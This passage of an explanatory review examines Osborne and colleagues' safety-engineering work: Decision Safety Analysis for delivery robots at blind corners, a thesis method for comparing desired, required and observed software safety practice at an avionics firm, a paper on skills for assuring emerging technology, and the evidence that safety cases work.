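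None of this helps much if the robot hasn't detected the corner, because it won't slow down or sound an alert. The building management system must therefore enforce lower speeds near blind corners. It can map the walls, but not a bag that somebody has just left against a desk, blocking the robot's view. The robot itself must detect temporary blind corners like this on its path. It might do so by checking whether its depth camera can see as far as it normally does at that spot.

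The sixth requirement is that the robot must not falsely detect blind corners, since a sudden stop could also be dangerous. Osborne and colleagues call a corner that the robot detects but that isn't there a "false negative". The usual term is false positive, and a false negative would be a real corner that the robot missed. This doesn't affect the analysis, because the table covers both errors. A more serious problem with the requirement is that no detector is free of false alarms, and making one more sensitive to bags will usually produce more of them. The engineers would therefore have to set acceptable rates for both errors. Osborne and colleagues acknowledge that defining the constraints in such requirements can be difficult, and leave it to later work.

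The second stage of SACE uses nearly the same method, but clarifies that the robot's belief is a possible cause of the hazardous scenario, not part of it. If the robot drives on at a real corner, the scenario is the same whether or not it knew about the corner. The engineers need to deal with each cause separately.

### How much did the evaluation show?

Osborne and colleagues applied DSA to the whole delivery system and obtained 32 safety requirements, 3 for the building management system and 29 for the robots. For comparison, they ran a full HAZOP on every logical node of the activity diagrams. This analysis took up 834 lines, required a lot of time and produced no further requirements for the robots. They concluded that DSA followed by a targeted HAZOP had found the same things far more efficiently.

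The result is encouraging, particularly because people doing exhaustive hazard studies can tire and may be thinking less carefully by line 700. But Osborne and colleagues do not report how many hours each method took, and they evaluated a method they had invented themselves. Their statement about the full HAZOP also covers only requirements on the robots.

Both analyses started from the same diagrams and the same ODM. If the ODM had left out a cleaner's trailing cable, both methods would probably have missed it, and their results would still have matched. The comparison therefore supports the claim that DSA loses little when it skips the safe branches of a diagram, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the diagram was complete. Osborne and colleagues warn that an element missing from the ODM could hide critical interactions. The 2024 method helps only partly, because it uses safety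 analysis, including DSA, to decide where the ODM needs more detail. Repeating the cycle can show that "door" should be "glass door", but it is much less likely to reveal a missing element such as the cable.

DSA saves effort by dropping outcomes judged to be safe, so it also depends on engineers judging them correctly. In the table above, stopping at a real corner is "safe but inefficient". In the SACE table, stopping is a possible obstruction hazard when a similar robot meets an object in its path. The situations differ slightly, but in either one a robot stopped in a corridor could obstruct a fire evacuation, and a team that had marked stopping as safe would not examine it further.

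Osborne and colleagues do not claim that their method generalises. They had tried it on only one robot system, in a building where a computer could control the doors, lift and lighting. They planned to apply it outdoors, to several robots at once, to decisions made in sequence and to robots that work alongside people. Osborne and Hawkins likewise say that they have demonstrated their approach in only one application, which used the same robots. A better test of both methods would be to give the robots to an independent team, have it write its own ODM, and compare the hazards it identifies with what goes wrong during several months of deliveries.

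### Should a robot decide as a person would?

Decisions in the DSA table are judged by their outcomes, so a robot could get every row right without reasoning at all like a person. Osborne has since taken up how much that matters in his "Puddle Problem" talk, written for a conference on IT asset and service management that BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, scheduled for 3 March 2026 in London. He uses a hypothetical decision to compare how people and machines decide, and considers what data, information and knowledge a machine needs to decide safely.

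Osborne thinks machines need not make decisions in the same way as people. In his view, we can reasonably expect them to copy some attributes of human decision-making, should not require them to copy others, and can be confident that they are already better than people at some things. When he announced the talk, he did not say which attributes belong in each group. For example, one might want a delivery robot to copy a person's caution about a floor that looks odd, but not the temptation to hurry because a package is late. The robot should also be better than a person at checking the floor as carefully on its hundredth trip of the day as on its first.

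A DSA table would count a robot's decision to slow down at a puddle as correct even if the robot was only responding to a low-friction sensor reading and had no understanding of what water is. That lack of understanding would matter if the puddle were spreading from under the door of an electrical cupboard. A person might well keep away and call somebody, but the robot would do so only if its engineers had thought of that case or its software could infer the danger.

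## Why might engineers with good methods still fall short in practice?

A team can know SACE and Decision Safety Analysis thoroughly and still do poor safety work, perhaps because the schedule leaves no time for the analysis or because the company's own procedures require something else. Osborne studied this kind of problem in his doctoral thesis, which covers software safety practice in general, not just for autonomous systems. He defines this practice as the work people do to ensure, and to show, that software contributes safely to a larger system, and he follows that work until the system enters service. *Understanding safety engineering practice* (Osborne, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) had already presented the approach in *Safety Science*, for safety engineering as a whole. Osborne developed the method and wrote the first draft, and two of his three co-authors, Richard Hawkins and Mark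 Nicholson, supervised.

### Remedies without a diagnosis

For decades, companies, standards committees and researchers have tried to improve safety engineering with new development processes, notations and kinds of analysis. Osborne thinks most of these attempts failed because nobody had first established what was keeping engineers from doing better. A checklist, for example, helps when people skip steps in a sound procedure, but if the procedure is wrong, the checklist only makes them follow it more faithfully. He also complains that people often judge a new method by whether it would have prevented one famous accident.

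Osborne's explanation is plausible, but its premise that earlier remedies failed is not well established. In his literature review, he found no empirical study of how effective software safety practice is, which suggests that nobody has measured whether the remedies failed either. His evidence that problems persist is partly anecdotal and includes his own experience as a consultant, and he writes only that the fixes "seem to have been largely ineffective". That is a good reason to study how engineers work before telling them to change, but it doesn't show that earlier remedies failed for the reason he gives.

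### Three forms of practice

Osborne distinguishes between the practice that would give the best safety outcomes (practice as desired), the practice that written processes require (practice as required), and what people actually do (practice as observed). Suppose the company with the delivery robots wants to catch every dangerous effect of a software change before the robots go back to work. Its procedure requires engineers to repeat the failure analysis after each change, but they repeat it only after changes they consider important.

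An auditor who found the engineers departing from the procedure would report a lapse and might recommend training. Before agreeing, Osborne wants to know why they departed from it. The procedure may be ambiguous, or the engineers may have dropped steps that add nothing to safety. They may also be doing something better, such as testing each change on a robot in the corridor. In that case they have noticed a fault in the procedure and are making up for it, and forcing them to follow the written version could make matters worse.

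If the procedure falls short of the desired practice, the company probably lost something when it turned its aims into instructions. If the procedure is better than the published standard behind it, the standard may need changing. Some procedures can't be followed as written because they contradict themselves, for example by requiring a report that nobody is assigned to write.

Even when people do exactly what the company requires, their work and the requirements may both fall short of practice as desired. People sometimes follow a process they know to be inadequate, which the safety researcher Sidney Dekker calls "malicious compliance". Earlier researchers had mostly compared two forms of work at a time, such as work as imagined and work as done. Osborne's third form, practice as desired, gives analysts a standard for judging the other two, although he accepts that a company's account of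 it may be incomplete or wrong.

### From models to causes

Osborne's process has ten steps. In the first four, an analyst models practice as desired, the relevant published standard, the company's own procedures, and practice as observed. The standard and the procedures both describe practice as required, but companies rarely follow a standard directly. They write their own procedures, which may lose some of the standard's intent.

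Osborne drew the models in an adapted form of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, a notation devised by Erik Hollnagel. Each hexagon represents an activity and has a place for its inputs, outputs, timing, controls, methods and resources. Triangles represent the documents and other items that an activity uses or produces. If a standard requires engineers to manage their assumptions but doesn't require anyone to write them down, the analyst adds the missing list in red.

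The other six steps are comparisons. The analyst compares the company's procedures (step 5) and the published standard (step 6) with practice as desired, then what people do with the procedures (step 7), and the procedures with the standard (step 8). Green marks full agreement, amber partial agreement and red no agreement. In step 9 the analyst asks whether people depart from the procedures to get closer to practice as desired. In step 10 the analyst asks whether they are following a different published standard, perhaps one they know well.

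A red mark shows only that two models disagree. To find out why, the analyst has to go back and interview people. The analyst then has to choose a remedy, consider its side effects, apply it and repeat the relevant steps. Osborne explains how to do all this in his thesis, *Identifying Effective Improvements to Software Safety Practice*, but he carries out only the modelling and comparison and does not test an improvement.

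### What happened at an avionics company

The main example is a company that makes avionics for military aircraft, which Osborne calls JB61834 to protect its identity. It gave him eight process documents from one aircraft programme, and these led him to 103 more that might be relevant to safety. He had no time for lengthy observation, so he interviewed the software team's leader, who had over 30 years' experience, and a safety engineer who had become the project's internal safety assessor.

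The company chose the "4+1 principles" of software safety, which Hawkins had helped to develop at York, as its standard for desired practice. Osborne turned them into measurable criteria and compared the company's practice with the first principle, that engineers must define safety requirements to address the software's contribution to hazards. One criterion is that engineers describe the specific ways the software could fail and so contribute to each hazard.

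According to the company's process documents, engineers had done a SHARD analysis, a hazard study adapted for software. The safety engineer told Osborne that it was really a HAZOP and had not covered the ways software fails. The software lead said the study treated the software as one block and looked only at failures outside it, such as the loss of a signal. The resulting requirements mostly restated what the software already had to do, and people thought them a waste of time. An auditor checking whether a hazard study existed might have been satisfied, but comparing the work with the first principle shows that the study failed to examine the software itself.

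During a later upgrade, a review found that these requirements were unfit for purpose. The team changed the way it wrote safety requirements, but nobody updated the process documents. Osborne thinks the engineers may have been correcting a weakness in the written process as they worked. The correction was partial, because the new method still left out some of the ways software could contribute to a hazard.

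In another case, the rule itself was at fault. Engineers followed the safety plan, which required them to divide safety targets equally among ten systems, regardless of how much each contributed to a hazard. When a system couldn't meet its share, they fell back on strategies that had worked before. They had no written guidance for this because the plan was based on the assumption that every system would meet its target.

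The published standard was ARP 4754A, a set of guidelines for developing civil aircraft and their systems. Osborne and colleagues concluded that ARP 4754A and its companion documents do not meet the first principle and clearly satisfy only one of its seven criteria, the description of the operating environment. In the thesis, Osborne found that the company's procedures did not fill the gaps he examined. For example, neither the standard nor the procedures specified when engineers should finish the system safety analyses. But he wrote the criteria himself, from principles developed at York, and he accepts that a standard may reasonably leave some details to companies. These omissions are measured against one account of good practice and are not evidence that aircraft developed under the standard are unsafe.

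The interviews also revealed friction between teams. The software lead said that the systems team considered its job finished once it had handed over its requirements, and did not welcome challenges to them. The requirements often arrived too late for the software team to make meaningful changes to the design.

When Osborne's team re-examined the older software, they found "nothing wrong", which he credited to good engineers whose work nobody had recorded. He thought the extra safety work did not make the product safer but let the company show a customer how safe it was. He attributed the project's successes to its people rather than its processes. If he was right, the software had been sound for years despite poor documents, though he was not a disinterested judge because his own team had worked on it.

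Two interviews are limited evidence for a model of what a whole project does, and people may describe their work as tidier than it is. Osborne acknowledges that the model describes practice "as disclosed" and draws no general conclusions from one company. He also tried the process on a firm that designs electric drives for cars, but the firm supplied only three process documents. His contact there then left, and the successor did not reply.

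### What three experts thought

Osborne's five goals for the process were that it be complete, easy to use, consistent in representing every form of practice, effective at finding impediments, and usable in any safety-critical industry. He recruited three independent experts, whom he keeps anonymous. After a tutorial, each modelled an extract from a published standard. They also tried a comparison and scored statements from 1 (fully disagree) to 5 (fully agree).

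| Statement | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The process covers everything that makes up software safety practice | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| The instructions are easy to follow | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| The symbols are easy to understand | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| The symbols are easy to use | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| No knowledge of formal modelling is needed | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Standard office software is enough | 3 | 4 | 5 |
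| The terminology is consistent | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The scores suggest that experienced people can learn the notation fairly easily, but the scores for completeness are less encouraging. Expert A pointed out that software safety depends on supporting work, such as quality and configuration management, that standards often take for granted. Osborne replies that this may be a criticism of existing standards rather than of his process. Expert B found that the models being compared differed in scope and used terms differently, which Osborne treats as a finding about safety practice rather than a problem with the notation. Either reply could be correct, but if criticism of the process can always count as a finding about practice, it becomes very hard for the process to fail the evaluation.

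Osborne acknowledges that three people are too few for statistical significance and that they tried only part of the process. Even without these limits, scores could not show whether the last two goals were met. Someone would have to do the follow-up investigations he left for later to find out whether the process identifies the impediments that matter, and one avionics company cannot represent every industry. He recommends, among other things, applying the full process to more projects, trying it in other sectors, and defining how competent the analyst must be. Defining competence is important because much of the process depends on somebody noticing what is missing.

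### The skills to do the work

At JB61834, people disagreed about how to interpret DO-178C, the aviation software standard, and none of them had been through a certification programme. New technology is likely to make such gaps in experience more common. In an unpublished 2023 discussion paper, *Skills for Assuring the Safe Adoption of Emerging Technology*, Osborne and Nicholson argue that existing ways of managing safety competence do not suit robotics, autonomous systems and machine learning. York's autonomy programme had asked its demonstration projects every quarter which skills their work needed, and most could not answer, even with help.

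Osborne and Nicholson also searched university prospectuses in Britain, Europe and North America. They found only two institutions, Hertfordshire and York, that taught the safety of such technology beyond an introductory level. As York staff they had a stake in the subject, and a prospectus can leave out much of what a course covers. Even so, York's master's course had room for only 20 students a year.

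They make five proposals:

- Make organisations more aware of the training their staff need.
- Do more research on competence frameworks for adopting technology safely.
- Update existing frameworks and qualifications, including Chartered Engineer status.
- Create more places on courses.
- Provide more money for training throughout people's careers.

Most of these suggestions are directions rather than plans, but others in the paper are more specific. Osborne and Nicholson suggest that research funders could make training a core part of any large technology grant. They also offer a template that links an organisation's tasks to the skills required and the people who have them, though they say it still needs development and validation.

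They ask whether professional bodies should formally review titles such as Chartered Engineer every five years. They cite an estimate that skills in general have a half-life of about five years, and technical skills only two and a half. Taken literally, this would leave only a quarter of an engineer's technical skills current after five years. The figures are too rough to set a timetable, but they suggest that engineers would also need regular training between reviews.

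### Does any of this make systems safer?

In *Safety Cases* (2021), Osborne's colleagues Habli, Alexander and Hawkins raised a more basic challenge, warning that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. The main review they cite relies on existing literature and on what people reported in interviews, and accounts of successful projects are little more than detailed anecdotes. They do not conclude that safety cases are useless, and they note that most other safety activities have the same problem. But a safety case costs money that a company could spend on something else, so they want to know whether it does more good than the alternatives, and in which circumstances.

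Habli and colleagues think researchers first need theories of how a safety case changes what people do. For example, writing a safety case might expose a contradiction that makes designers reconsider how safe their system is, but perhaps only if they respect the person who found it. Researchers could then test such a theory against rivals, including ones unfavourable to safety cases.

Habli and colleagues sketch a study of aircraft software that would compare a safety case in GSN with a detailed hazard log and with the usual DO-178C documents. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to check whether engineers better understood how the software contributes to hazards, then count the safety events caused by software over five years of operation. One hypothesis is that a clearer and more rigorous argument would make little difference for a conventional wheel-braking system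 but would reduce such events for an aircraft that taxis itself. They admit that the study would be expensive and consider case studies of real projects more practical.

Osborne's research answers part of this challenge. Habli and colleagues want researchers to find out how people develop safety cases now and what problems they have, and his process is a systematic way to do that. At JB61834, it showed that the documents pointed to the project safety engineer as the person who approves a safety case, while the interviews pointed to the person responsible for the hazard. Osborne suspected that the documents were out of date.

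Osborne does not measure safety outcomes. He doesn't compare accident or fault rates, or test safety cases against an alternative. In his process, an impediment is whatever keeps a company from its desired practice, so a company could remove every impediment and learn only that it now follows that practice. This may not make its systems safer, since the software lead described sound software with poor paperwork. To find out, researchers could apply the process at several companies before and after a change, and count the dangerous software faults that each company finds late in testing or in service. Accidents would probably be too rare to show a difference.
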